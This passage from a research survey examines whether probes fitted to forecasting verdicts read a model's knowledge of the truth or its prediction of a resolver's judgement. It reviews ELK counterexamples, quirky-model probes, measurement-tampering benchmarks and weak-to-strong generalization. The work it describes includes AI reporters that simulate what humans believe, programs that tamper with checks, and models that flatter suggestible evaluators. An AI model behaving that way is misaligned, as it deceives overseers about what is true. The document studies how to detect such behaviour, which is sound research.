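When both the truth feature and the resolver feature are on the list, choosing questions carefully helps only partly. In the comments under the 2022 plan for finding a model's beliefs, a reader objected that people are sometimes confident and wrong, so the "what a human would say" feature need not fall back to 50/50 on hard questions. Burns replied that researchers can pick examples on which people have no real opinion. Similarly, a researcher could use only questions with verdicts that are beyond dispute. This removes the reason to prefer the resolver feature, but the two features then tie, as in Theorem 5.2.

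Some rule then has to break the tie, such as choosing the feature with the strongest signal in the activations. *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge* says a model's knowledge may have a stronger signal than other truth-like features, but asks for experimental confirmation. It also expects human operators to struggle to identify the right feature in models that are good at playing roles. The probes that learned Alice's opinion of a film are a reason for caution, since someone else's view can have the strongest signal.

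Choosing from a short list of directions offers some protection, but the researcher loses it by adjusting the chosen direction to fit the resolver's verdicts better. In a model with 4,096 activations per token, a direction has 4,096 adjustable weights, and fitting them could turn a direction that tracks truth into one that tracks a mix of truth and the resolver's verdicts. Adjusting the direction amounts to training a probe on the resolver's feedback, so the reasoning behind Theorem 5.1 applies much more directly.

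### The case that truth is simpler

Training would favor honest answers if they were easier to produce than simulated ones. Christiano and colleagues found it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy scenes would also answer honestly about hard ones. The predictor already has to work out what is happening, so translating its conclusions into human language may be the most natural way to answer. A human simulator must also work out what a person would infer from the footage.

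Burns discussed this argument with another commenter, probably Paul Christiano, since Burns's answer refers to the commenter's thinking on ELK. The commenter argued that if a model represents truth along a single direction, reading it is much simpler than almost any strategy for calculating answers that merely look true, and that consistency checks should rule out most of the other strategies. The view's central hypothesis is that "report the truth" is simpler than "minimize loss", where minimizing loss means using everything the model knows to give whatever answer the training labels reward.

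The commenter thought this hypothesis was more likely than not to hold, at least for models up to some way past human level, and that it would be "kind of crazy" if every proposed approach failed. But they saw less reason to expect a simple representation once a model understands things that people don't. Its concepts might then not neatly match any human sentence.

Burns gave a probability of about 75–80% that future models will represent truth much as current ones represent sentiment, the positive or negative tone of a text, and guessed that the commenter might be at 60%. The figures are not quite comparable. Most of Burns's probability came from the possibility that researchers could easily modify a model so that it represents truth, for example with a suitable prompt. The commenter's "better than even" was about how easy truth is to read compared with the answer that minimizes loss.

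The simplicity argument is weaker when the choice is among features the model already has. A reporter that simulates a human is complicated because it has to carry out the simulation, but a probe for a resolver feature doesn't have to simulate anyone. If the model has already predicted the verdict and stored the prediction along some direction, a probe can read it with one weighted sum, just as it would read truth, so simplicity favours neither feature. The argument helps mainly when the model has not predicted the verdict, because a linear probe can't compute that prediction itself.

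Whether a model computes such a prediction probably depends on the prompt. Predicting what a platform's staff will record is of little use in processing a news story about freight. But if the prompt contains the platform's name, the resolution criteria and a request for the probability that the question resolves Yes, the model needs to predict the staff's decision. A researcher might therefore do better to extract features from plain statements about the event. This is an inference, and features found with one wording may not carry over to another.

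If truth has some advantage in simplicity, a preference for simplicity can break ties, but it would have to be strong to outweigh even a few departures. A researcher can measure the advantage in bits and combine it with the evidence from verdicts. Each bit doubles the odds in favour of the truth feature, so a single bit is enough to tip the choice if the features tie on the verdicts. A departure that counts 19 to 1 against the truth feature is worth about 4.2 bits. Three such departures amount to about 12.7 bits, so the truth feature would need to be simpler by more than that to stay ahead.

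The commenter also said that adding labels should make an unsupervised method more likely to work, but that a researcher who needs them to get good performance should probably assume overfitting. When the labels are verdicts, the overfitting might be to the resolver's habits. If one feature's lead depends on three verdicts in a thousand, those three are worth checking closely before anyone trusts the feature.

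### Counterexamples to simple tests

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for ways to obtain the direct translator, and received 197 proposals. It grouped most of them by the counterexamples that defeat them. Several groups try to exploit ways that honest reporting is simpler or more natural than simulation.

One proposal is to penalise a reporter for using too much of the predictor's internal state. The Center's counterexample is that the reporter may need fewer activations to determine what a human will believe than to determine what is true. The Halden question shows how this could happen on a forecasting platform. A model may be able to predict the verdict just from the fact that news agencies will report a sale, but to estimate the world state it also needs information about who controls the buyer. A researcher who broke ties in favour of the simpler feature could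 therefore select the resolver feature.

Another family of strategies rewards reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's state. The rationale is that when two different scenes look identical on camera, only the direct translator's answers can differ. A counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's state as a random seed. It works out which situations a human would consider possible given the footage and how probable each one is, uses the seed to pick one at random, and answers as if that one were real. Its answers vary from scene to scene, but the variation has nothing to do with the diamond.

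A feature that behaved like this on labelled questions would score badly against the verdicts. Suppose public evidence supports a probability of 35% for each question in a group, and the feature reads 100% on a random 35% of them and 0% on the rest. Its expected Brier score is 0.455, twice the 0.2275 for a constant reading of 35%. Forecasting data therefore provide a check that the vault example lacks, although the resolver feature would pass it easily.

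Other proposals are to look for signs that a reporter contains a model of people. If a second AI can easily adapt the reporter to predict other human behaviour, such as how unsure people are, the reporter is probably a human simulator. A researcher could similarly test whether a candidate feature also helps predict how long the staff will take to resolve a question. The Center's counterexample is a human simulator so scrambled that nobody can adapt it to anything else, but still simpler than the direct translator.

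Another idea is to require a reporter's answers to change gradually. The Center describes a robber who puts up a screen showing a false picture of the vault, more quickly on each attempt. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two camera frames. The ninth and tenth attempts are almost the same event, and the direct translator treats them alike, but the human simulator suddenly reports that the diamond is safe. A resolver feature might jump similarly if Halden moved the disclosure about its chairman from the last page the staff read to the page after it. But a small change is hard to define. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, adding the word "not" barely alters its state but reverses the meaning, so an honest reporter's answers would also have to jump.

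Some of these counterexamples seem less of a problem when a researcher chooses among features that formed before anyone devised the test. Training that penalised recognisable simulators might produce a scrambled one, but there is no obvious reason why ordinary language-model training would. Choosing among eight candidates also puts far less pressure on a test than searching through millions of possible reporters. The counterexample about needing fewer activations does not depend on such pressure, only on resolvers looking at less than the full evidence, which they often do.

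The candidate features may also be less distinct than the theory assumes. The Center discussed a proposal to compress the predictor's state and expected that, in practice, the best compression would translate directly in some places and imitate humans in others. A single direction in a language model could be mixed in the same way, tracking the actual outcome for questions about elections and the resolver's likely verdict for questions about company sales. Good behaviour on one topic would then be weak evidence of good behaviour on another.

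### Modelling truth and assertion separately

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a different approach, a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals of its own and would try to explain the world instead of imitating or pleasing people. It would treat a sentence in its data as evidence that somebody wrote it, and the truth of that sentence as a separate unknown that may help explain why they did. For a forecasting question, such a system could have one variable for the state of the world, another for the resolver's verdict, and a model of how the resolver gets from the first to the second. Researchers would then not have to guess which of several unlabelled directions represented the state of the world and which represented the verdict.

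However, naming a variable doesn't ensure that it tracks the right thing. An f_R of 0.90 on the Halden question could come from an f_W of 0.05 and a resolver who usually overlooks such an annex, or from an f_W of 0.90 and a resolver who never errs. Both explanations predict the same verdicts, so a system that learned only from verdicts could settle on either. Friedl and colleagues state that their results also apply to non-agentic systems such as Scientist AI. To distinguish the two explanations, the system would have to learn about the world state from other evidence, such as the annex itself or a register of the buyer's shareholders.

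## Experiments with deliberately flawed labels

Several groups have tested whether actual models behave as the theory allows. They use tasks for which they know both the correct answers and the answers of a flawed judge, so they can see which of the two a method tracks. The judge may be a fictional character, a set of sensors or a smaller AI model. None of these experiments uses forecasting questions with real resolvers, so they provide evidence about resolvers' verdicts only by analogy.

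How close the analogy is depends largely on where the judge's errors are. In some experiments, researchers train a probe on correct labels and then test it on questions that the judge gets wrong. In others, the training labels contain the errors, as a set of verdicts would.

### Quirky models

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models (trained them further on a narrower set of examples) to answer correctly when a question came with the name Alice and to follow a flawed rule when it came with the name Bob. For example, Bob accepts a sum if it equals the true total with the first digit raised by one, and takes a city to be its region's capital if it is the largest city there. They fine-tuned eight base models separately on each of twelve sets of questions, which gave 96 "quirky" models.

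Bob stands in for the resolver because his errors follow a rule that the model can predict. Mallen and colleagues trained the probes only on Alice's questions, and in the main test only on the easiest quarter of them. On those questions the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe for either one would fit the labels. They point out this ambiguity, which resembles the case where every verdict is right and a truth feature and a resolver feature fit the verdicts equally well. They then applied the probes to the hardest quarter of Bob's questions, where the correct answer differs from the one the model is about to give.

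They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best probe reached 0.79 on Bob's hard questions. A probe trained on Bob's own labels scored 0.53, and one trained on correct labels for Alice's questions scored 0.87 on her hard ones. The best probe therefore recovered about 75% of the gap between those two scores. When it didn't have to generalize from easy to hard questions, it recovered 89%.

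Probes in the middle layers usually kept tracking the truth, while those in later layers sometimes switched to tracking whatever the model was about to output. Mallen and colleagues therefore recommend using the earliest layer where the probe's advantage over chance is at least 95% of the best layer's, measured on questions like those used in training. When a model is asked for the probability of a Yes verdict, a similar switch could make features from late layers more likely to carry the predicted verdict, though nobody appears to have checked this.

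The model still represented the truth when it gave Bob's answers. A final-layer probe given correct labels for Bob's questions could read the truth almost as well as it could for Alice's (0.862 against 0.867).

Mallen and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, training probes on Bob's labels and applying them to Alice's questions. These probes did not follow the model's output either, even though that output was now correct. This suggests that they had learned Bob's rule. Of the tests on quirky models, this is the most like fitting a probe to verdicts, because the training labels contained the judge's systematic errors.

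Two of the seven probing methods were unsupervised, including contrast-consistent search. Both recovered an average of 54% of the gap when trained only on Alice's easy questions. Training them on all the questions, which an unsupervised method should allow, cut this to 15% for contrast-consistent search and 36% for the other method. Usefully, with both methods, a probe that did well on the training questions rarely went on to follow Bob.

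A second approach is to detect when a model is answering as Bob, without working out the right answer. Mallen and colleagues compared each question's probe readings across all layers with the readings typical of Alice's easy questions, and the best version separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, suspected that such detectors were partly responding to the name. They used 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names, built detectors from four of the Alice-like names, and tested them on other names. Detection became harder, or no easier, on almost every set of questions. One detector, which could also use unlabelled test questions, averaged 0.94 on Mistral 7B but only 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B, and no detector worked on every model and task. In five combinations of model and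 task, the model never learned to answer differently for the two kinds of names.

### Measurements that can be fooled

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) uses flawed measurements instead of a flawed character. One of its four datasets turns the diamond-and-vault story into short Python programs. A protector and a robber run commands that may remove the diamond, and three checks then report the maximum shine in the vault, the maximum hardness, and the text the vault prints. A program can pass all three even though the diamond is gone, for instance by leaving an equally hard rock in the vault and overwriting the other two checks.

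Roger and colleagues call such a case a fake positive. It is a predictable departure, because the text contains everything a model needs to predict both the theft and the misleading measurements.

| Dataset | What is true | What the judge goes by | Fake positives in the training data | Techniques that beat simple baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | The diamond is still there | Three checks on the vault | 8% | Four |
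| Generated stories | An AI earned its profit target | What an auditor would find | 13% | Three |
| Text properties | A text meets a condition | Signs left by an edit that the condition triggers | 2% | Two |
| Function correctness | A program is right | Whether it passes its tests | 4.5% | None |

Each dataset has a trusted part, in which the measurements always match the truth, and a larger untrusted part, in which they may not and researchers have only the measurements. Researchers first fine-tune a model to predict the measurements, then look for a probe that scores real positives above fake ones. Roger and colleagues warn that fine-tuning guarantees the model will have a direction representing the measurements, and that the truth may be hard to isolate from it. The same difficulty would arise with a model trained to predict verdicts.

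The most direct approach is to train a probe on the trusted examples, where every label is correct. On the generated stories, this probe had an AUROC well below 0.5, so it scored fake positives above real ones more often than not. Correct labels alone were therefore not enough to produce a probe that tracks the truth. However, the stories with fake profits differ from the others in many ways, and the probe may have picked up something other than the auditor's view.

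One of the more successful techniques uses disagreement among the measurements. If the object in a vault shines like a diamond but isn't hard enough, something is probably wrong, so the researchers train a probe to recognise such cases and then use it to flag tampering when all the measurements agree. On a small model, this separated real from fake diamonds with an AUROC of 0.93. A forecasting question usually has a single verdict, so the technique would need extra evidence, such as several platforms' verdicts on the same event.

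### Probes that follow someone else's opinion

Without trusted labels, a probe may pick up whichever signal is strongest in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues prove that any yes-or-no property can reach the best possible loss in contrast-consistent search. Their second theorem covers probes that give graded probabilities. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to the Yes version of a question and 0.2 to the No version. Replacing these with 0.1 and 0.8 reverses the answer, but the consistency penalty is 0.01 either way. The confidence penalty is also unchanged if it treats high and low probabilities alike, as in a corrected version that Farquhar and colleagues use. Reversing the answers to the right questions can therefore turn any probe into a probe for any chosen property without changing the loss.

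When Farquhar and colleagues ended half of a set of film-review prompts with the word "Banana" and the other half with "Shed", many probes learned which word was present and did no better than chance on the reviews. They note that the probes that tracked Alice's opinion of a film might likewise have detected only whether two words in the prompt, each "positive" or "negative", were the same.

A subtler experiment avoids that problem by never stating Alice's opinion on the question being asked. The prompt shows Alice sorting texts by topic. Alice dislikes capitalism and mislabels texts about companies, but labels the rest correctly. The prompt then presents a new text. Almost half of the probes from contrast-consistent search gave Alice's wrong answer on company texts, though these probes did well on other topics. They differed from the other probes only in their random starting values.

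Farquhar and colleagues used labels to decide which end of each direction meant "true". These labels came only from texts that were not about companies, on which Alice is right, so they fitted probes that would follow Alice as well as those that would not. Other unsupervised methods mostly gave the correct topic in this experiment, and a probe trained with correct labels worked well in all the paper's experiments.

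Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, repeated this kind of test with more methods and more natural distractions. For each school maths problem, the model had to tell a correct solution from an incorrect one. When the prompt added that a character agreed with one of the two, picked at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation lowered most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. In another test, the prompt asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct. All but one family of methods gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual accuracy. Even a probe trained only on correct labels for simple number comparisons did this.

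The exception was a family of methods that combines many candidate directions. One version uses up to 256 of them and gives more weight to those that do well on the labelled number comparisons, which is fairly close to Burns's plan for choosing among truth-like features. It helped with some distractions but not reliably, even though the labels contained no errors.

Canavan and colleagues also mixed the maths solutions with political value judgements, on which a good probe should give middling scores. Every method spread its scores almost as widely on the value judgements as on the maths. Burns's test relies on some features falling back towards 50/50 when nobody knows the answer. If probes give extreme scores even on questions without a factual answer, an extreme score is weak evidence that the model has any information about the answer.

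Unsupervised methods may miss a judge's private habits. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tests a method that searches for labels that are consistent and mutually predictable according to the model. In one test, the method had to pick the better of two poems, but the "right" answer was secretly the poem that mentioned the sun. It did no better than guessing. By analogy, a search without labels is unlikely to find a feature for an odd rule used by one platform's staff, but a probe could learn the rule from labels that follow it.

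### Errors inside the labels

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new questions, and trained a larger model on those labels. The small model serves as the resolver, and its errors go directly into the larger model's training data. They took the gap between the small model's accuracy and the accuracy the larger model reaches when trained on correct labels, and measured what share of it the larger model recovered when trained on the small model's labels.

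The larger model, or student, nearly always outperformed its supervisor. On 22 language datasets, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when a GPT-2-level model supervised it. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap when predicting which chatbot replies people prefer.

Students also copied some of the supervisor's errors. If a supervisor is right on 70% of questions and the student repeats none of its errors, they can agree on at most 70%. In the experiments, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. It also grew with training, so stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on the language tasks. However, finding that moment requires correct labels.

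Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones. Burns and colleagues reduced the copying further by adding a term to the training loss that rewards a student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical share recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

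These results seem to favour truth over imitation, but they depend on how easily the student can predict the errors. Burns and colleagues showed this with linear probes on science questions. They trained a weak supervisor on only some of the numbers in a model's activations and gave the student all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly. The student improved little on its supervisor. When they instead flipped correct labels at random until the accuracy was just as low, the student was much more accurate than its labels. In a third version, they took a supervisor that used 300 of the numbers and added random flips to its answers. The student removed most of the random errors but kept the predictable ones, so it was about as accurate as the original supervisor. The theory of scoring against verdicts predicts this pattern.

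The most extreme test put the judge's answer in the prompt, in a sentence such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" Students then recovered an average of 0.2% of the gap, compared with around 20% on the original tasks. With the added confidence term, the average was 4.6%, compared with around 80%.

Human resolvers may lie between these cases. Language models learn from text full of human judgements, whereas the students had no particular reason to have learned how a small model errs. Burns and colleagues expect future models to predict very well what people will think and say, and warn that their setup may therefore understate the danger of imitation. The finding that larger students copy less may not hold when the supervisor is a person.

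Training on flawed labels did make linear probes more accurate. Probes trained with correct labels averaged 72% accuracy on the original models and 78% after the models were fine-tuned on the weak labels, close to the 82% reached after fine-tuning on correct labels. So a model trained on a flawed judge's answers may represent the truth more clearly than before, but the researchers still needed correct labels to extract it.

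Later work has looked more closely at which errors students inherit. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) tests whether the similarity between supervisor and student predicts the student's improvement, using 12 pairs of open models on 15 tasks. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) cites evidence that improvement depends on both accuracy and how well the two models' strengths complement each other. According to its own analysis, a student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest, so the most accurate supervisor isn't always the best one. This suggests that two forecasting platforms with the same error rate could differ greatly in how useful their labels are for training, depending on how predictable their errors are.

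### Describing the judge to the model

In another recent approach, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) keep the flawed labels but attach to each training example a description of the evaluator that produced its label. After training, they replace this with a description of a stricter or fairer evaluator than any in the training data, hoping the model will meet that standard too.

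In one experiment, Harris and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on political articles written from four partisan viewpoints, each labelled with its viewpoint. When they then asked for articles under the label "UNBIASED", the model was even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% after the same training without labels and 49.4% with shuffled labels. The model had scored 82.0% before training, so the method undid a little under half of the damage. Harris and colleagues treat the numbers as only indicative because closely related models wrote the training articles and graded the results.

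Their other experiment tested flattery. Qwen2.5-7B had to accept or reject a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem. Rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1, while accepting it earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on how suggestible the evaluator was. When trained with labels that described this suggestibility and then given a label of 0%, the model accepted 21.6% of incorrect answers, compared with 47.9% without labels. The 21.6% is an average over nine training runs. In six, the model learned to respond strongly to the label, and in three it remained about as agreeable as the original model.

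This test was also easier than it may look, because honesty earned more than flattery whenever the evaluator's suggestibility was below 1, so part of the training range rewarded the right behaviour. The political experiment had no examples that rewarded the right behaviour, and its improvement was smaller.

To apply the method to forecasting, researchers could label each past question with how its resolver worked, for example "staff relied on agency reports" or "staff read every filing", and then ask the model for a prediction under a resolver who checks everything. They would need to know how careful each resolver had been. Even then, the model might predict a very careful judge's verdict instead of reporting its own estimate, a possibility the Alignment Research Center raised with its series of increasingly careful judges. Such a prediction might still be good enough for most forecasting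 questions.

### How closely the designs match verdicts

The experiments differ most in which labels the researchers used to train or choose the probe or model.

| Work | Flawed judge | Labels used for training or selection |
|---|---|---|
| Mallen and colleagues, main test | Bob's rule | Correct labels on easy questions |
| Roger and colleagues | Checks, an auditor, program tests | Correct labels on trusted examples, flawed measurements on the rest |
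| Farquhar and colleagues | Alice's opinion | None, except to decide which end of a direction means "true" |
| Canavan and colleagues | A character's approval, political leaning | None, or correct labels from an easier task |
| Burns and colleagues | A smaller model | The judge's own answers |
| Harris and colleagues | Partisan or suggestible evaluators | The judge's feedback, with a description of the judge |

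Verdicts most resemble the labels used by Burns and colleagues, because both contain unmarked errors. However, a platform's staff probably make far fewer mistakes than a model at the level of GPT-2, and many of their mistakes may be unpredictable. Using verdicts to choose a feature most resembles the weighted ensembles of Canavan and colleagues, which use labels to choose among existing directions. None of these experiments uses labels with a few systematic errors to choose from a short list of features.

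The planted judges may also be unusually easy to find. Mallen and colleagues trained Bob's rule into their models on thousands of examples, each marked by a single name, and detection became harder once Johnston and colleagues varied the names. A model would learn about a real resolver from scattered text about many platforms, and its representation of that resolver might be closely mixed with its estimate of the event. Such a feature is less likely to appear on a list of candidates, and so less likely to be selected. But if it did appear, it would be harder to recognise, and success at separating Alice from Bob would be little evidence that researchers could separate it from the truth.

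Few papers in this literature use errors made by real people. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* includes one small set, in which five annotators guessed which of two blog posts was written by a man. Only 60% of their answers to the test questions were correct, but their answers were perfectly consistent with one another, so a check for logical consistency would not have detected the errors.

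## Measurements on existing language models

Nobody appears to have searched for a resolver feature in a language model without a planted judge. But some researchers have trained probes on forecasting outcomes, others have found separate features for truth and for what particular people believe, and one group has tested whether models can reproduce disputed verdicts.

### A probe trained on forecasting outcomes

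Raphaël Sarfati, Pratyush Ranjan Tiwari and colleagues came closest to a direct test in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*. They studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of the open model Qwen3-8B further trained in forecasting. The questions are open-ended, such as where a court hearing will take place. For each one, the model usually reads five news articles, reasons in writing, and gives a short answer with a probability that this answer is correct.

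The probes use the model's activations to predict whether that answer will match the recorded one. Sarfati and colleagues tried all 36 layers, seven points in the reasoning and three ways of pooling activations across tokens. They chose a "covariance" probe applied to layer 21 late in the reasoning. It reduces each token's activations to two lists of 64 numbers, multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other, and averages the products over the text. A weighted sum of these averages gives the prediction. The probe has about half a million adjustable weights, so it has far more capacity than a single direction to learn a judge's habits.

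The probe and the model's stated confidence ranked 3,020 answers, ten for each of 302 test questions, about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. But the probe's probabilities were closer to the actual success rates. Expected calibration error measures this by grouping answers with similar confidence and averaging the gap between each group's confidence and its share of correct answers. The error was 0.044 for the probe, compared with 0.093 for stated confidence. For instance, when the model stated a probability of about 0.93, only 70% of its answers were correct.

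| Model | Questions | Calibration error, probe | Calibration error, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | Main test set | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | Sky Sports | 0.064 | 0.089 |
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | Al Jazeera | 0.140 | 0.178 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Version of the main test set | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Version of the main test set | 0.102 | 0.255 |

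The Sky Sports and Al Jazeera questions differ from the training data in theme and format. The model's stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones on the Al Jazeera questions (AUROC 0.587).

If the probe is better calibrated than stated confidence but ranks answers equally well, that doesn't show it has any extra information. A researcher could get a similar improvement by replacing each stated probability with the success rate usually observed at that level. The two GLM models, which had no special training for this task, provide stronger evidence because their probes also ranked answers better than stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.768 against 0.669 for GLM-4.7-Flash and 0.783 against 0.691 for GLM-4.5-Air. When Sarfati and colleagues removed cases in which the reasoning had already revealed the answer or its probability, the advantage held for GLM-4.5-Air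 but was no longer statistically clear for GLM-4.7-Flash.

The probe might also be detecting how hard the question is. Probes at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, already reached an AUROC of about 0.76. All ten attempts at a question share the same prompt, so these probes can only pick out questions the model tends to get right, not which attempts at a question are right. Many of these questions are easy to recognise, since the model was right 86–94% of the time when an article in the prompt mentioned the recorded answer and 26–33% of the time otherwise. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) similarly reports that probes on activations taken before a model starts writing can predict both how difficult people find a question and whether the model will succeed.

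The early probe may instead measure the model's confidence in an answer it has already chosen. A larger version of the forecaster gave its usual answer on 67% of the test questions when Sarfati and colleagues made it answer without reasoning.

Correctness probes can do more than recognise easy questions. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a given book, and trained a probe to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The probe ranked answers to the same question better than the model's own output probabilities did, with an average relative improvement of 40%. For 9% of the questions, it ranked the correct answer first even though the model had not produced that answer in any of the 1,000 samples. Each question has a single, undisputed answer, so a resolver's habits would have little effect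 on which answers were judged correct.

Changing the evidence in the prompt also moves the forecasting probe. Sarfati and colleagues removed real articles from some prompts and added a misleading one to others. In 84% of 1,792 cases, the probe moved in the same direction as the model's stated probability. The probe is therefore unlikely to respond only to the wording of the question. But news that makes an event more likely usually also makes the resolver more likely to judge that it happened, so a truth feature and a resolver-predicting feature would both have moved.

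### How OpenForesight produces its labels

The forecasting questions come from OpenForesight, a dataset that Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*. An AI model, DeepSeek v3, read about 248,000 news articles and wrote up to three questions from each, with resolution criteria and a short answer copied from the article. Another model, Llama-4-Maverick, discarded 60% of these questions, most often because the article did not clearly settle the answer. After further filtering, 52,183 questions remained for training.

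Chandak and colleagues took more care with the test set. They used a stronger model to generate 1,000 questions from news outlets that did not appear in the training data. They then kept only the questions that a different AI system could answer correctly with a search tool, removed those that had resolved too early, and checked the rest by hand, leaving 302 questions.

One example question is who will be confirmed as prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025. Under the resolution criteria, the evidence is the Ukrainian parliament's official announcement, but the recorded answer, Yulia Svyrydenko, came from a live blog in *The Guardian*. The two sources agree here. If a news article were wrong, however, the dataset would record the article's answer regardless of the official source.

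An AI judge then decides whether a forecast matches the recorded answer. The resolver for these forecasts is therefore a chain of a journalist, a model that writes questions and a model that grades answers. In tests by Chandak and colleagues, two AI judges agreed on about 97% of answers, and their grading was at least 95% accurate in manual checks. Sarfati and colleagues also used an AI judge to label answers for their probes.

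The grader is probably the easiest part of the chain to predict. For the question about the court hearing, the criteria require the official name of the venue, and the recorded answer is "Westminster Magistrates' Court". Suppose a forecaster answers "Westminster court" and a lenient grader accepts it. A truth feature that applied the criteria strictly would give this answer a low probability of being correct, while a resolver feature that reflected the grader's leniency would give it a high one. A probe trained on thousands of such grades could learn the leniency without anyone noticing, because the same grader also marks the test.

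The data can't show whether this happened, because each answer has only one label and nobody separately recorded whether it met the criteria. The filters also probably removed many of the questions on which the two features would differ, since they discarded unclear cases and, in the test set, answers that a second system could not confirm. If predictable departures made up 0.3% of the remaining test questions, a set of 302 would contain about one on average and would have a 40% chance of containing none. The layer-21 probe would score almost the same whether it reads the model's estimate of the facts, its estimate of the grade, or a mixture of both.

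Sarfati and colleagues also trained correctness probes on mathematics problems, where the answer key is rarely in doubt. On competition problems unlike those in the training data, a probe on Qwen3-8B reached an AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.752 for the best alternative measure of confidence. A model can therefore carry information about correctness in a field where resolvers have little influence. However, these were new probes trained on mathematics, so the result doesn't show what the forecasting probe detects.

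### Truth and the beliefs of an earlier era

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* by Sturgeon, Africa and Black gives better evidence that a model can hold several truth-like features. Their main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B. For each of 15 historical characters, such as Charles Darwin in about 1882, they collected 120 false statements the character would have believed and 120 the character would have rejected. For example, Darwin would probably have accepted that "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves".

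A linear probe separated the believed falsehoods from the rejected ones with 95.2% accuracy. Sturgeon and colleagues found that its direction was almost at right angles to that of an ordinary truth probe, with a cosine similarity of −0.003 (0 means right angles and 1 means identical directions). On average, the truth probe scored the believed falsehoods about as low as the rejected ones, at −1.10 and −0.97, compared with +0.41 for statements that were true and accepted at the time.

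This makes a separate resolver feature more plausible, since the model distinguishes what certain people would accept from what is true. But the near-zero similarity is partly due to the design. Both sets of statements are false today, so truth could not help the era-belief probe tell them apart. Verdicts on forecasting questions usually match the facts, so a probe fitted to them would probably be much more similar to a truth probe.

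The two sets may also differ in ways that have little to do with belief. The instructions for generating the believed falsehoods specified superseded theories and common misconceptions of the time, while those for the rejected falsehoods included fabricated historical claims. A probe might therefore partly detect how plausible a statement sounds. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their truth probe may similarly track coherence, or how likely a statement is to appear in text, instead of belief. They also note that it learned from plain factual statements and may capture something different when applied to plausible old errors.

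Cosine similarity can be misleading too. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested how well cosine similarity predicts whether a probe trained on one kind of statement works on another. Ordinary cosine similarity explained 56% of the variation in performance, while a version that gives more weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot explained 98%.

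Two probes can have a cosine similarity of 0 and still give highly correlated scores. Suppose a model's activations consist of two independent numbers, one with a variance of 100 and the other with a variance of 1. One probe adds the numbers and another subtracts the second from the first. Their directions are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0, but both scores depend almost entirely on the first number, and their correlation is 99/101, or about 0.98. In the role-play study, the truth probe's similar scores for believed and rejected falsehoods are therefore better evidence of separation than the cosine is. Applying the era-belief probe to statements that are true today, some accepted at the time and some rejected, would test whether its scores vary with acceptance when truth is held constant.

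Ying and colleagues also found that the features a truth probe picks up depend on the examples used to train it. Probes trained on one kind of truth, such as definitions, generally worked on others, such as logic or facts about fictional worlds. They mostly failed to detect when a model had changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise (AUROCs of about 0.55). They also failed when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that the user would expect false statements. A probe trained on all these situations together did well on all of them. The model therefore has broad truth directions as well as narrow ones, and a probe trained on easy facts may miss the broad ones. Someone choosing among truth-like features could face several partial ones, each reliable on some topics but unreliable when another person's opinion is involved.

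Training can also shift the truth feature. In the role-play study, Sturgeon and colleagues used a scale on which the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. Training Llama on answers written in character raised the scores of the believed falsehoods by only 0.05, although the model played its characters convincingly. More intensive character training raised them by 0.12. Training that made the model broadly malicious, an effect known as emergent misalignment, raised scores by 0.28 for falsehoods that denied or excused historical atrocities.

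In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues trained models to accept specific false facts. Standard truth probes then tended to classify the implanted claims as true and the original facts as false. By analogy, a forecaster trained heavily on verdicts might represent some of the resolver's mistakes as facts. Its truth and resolver features would then give the same answer on those questions, so comparing them would no longer reveal the mistakes. No published experiment appears to have tested this with forecasting verdicts.

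### What another person has seen

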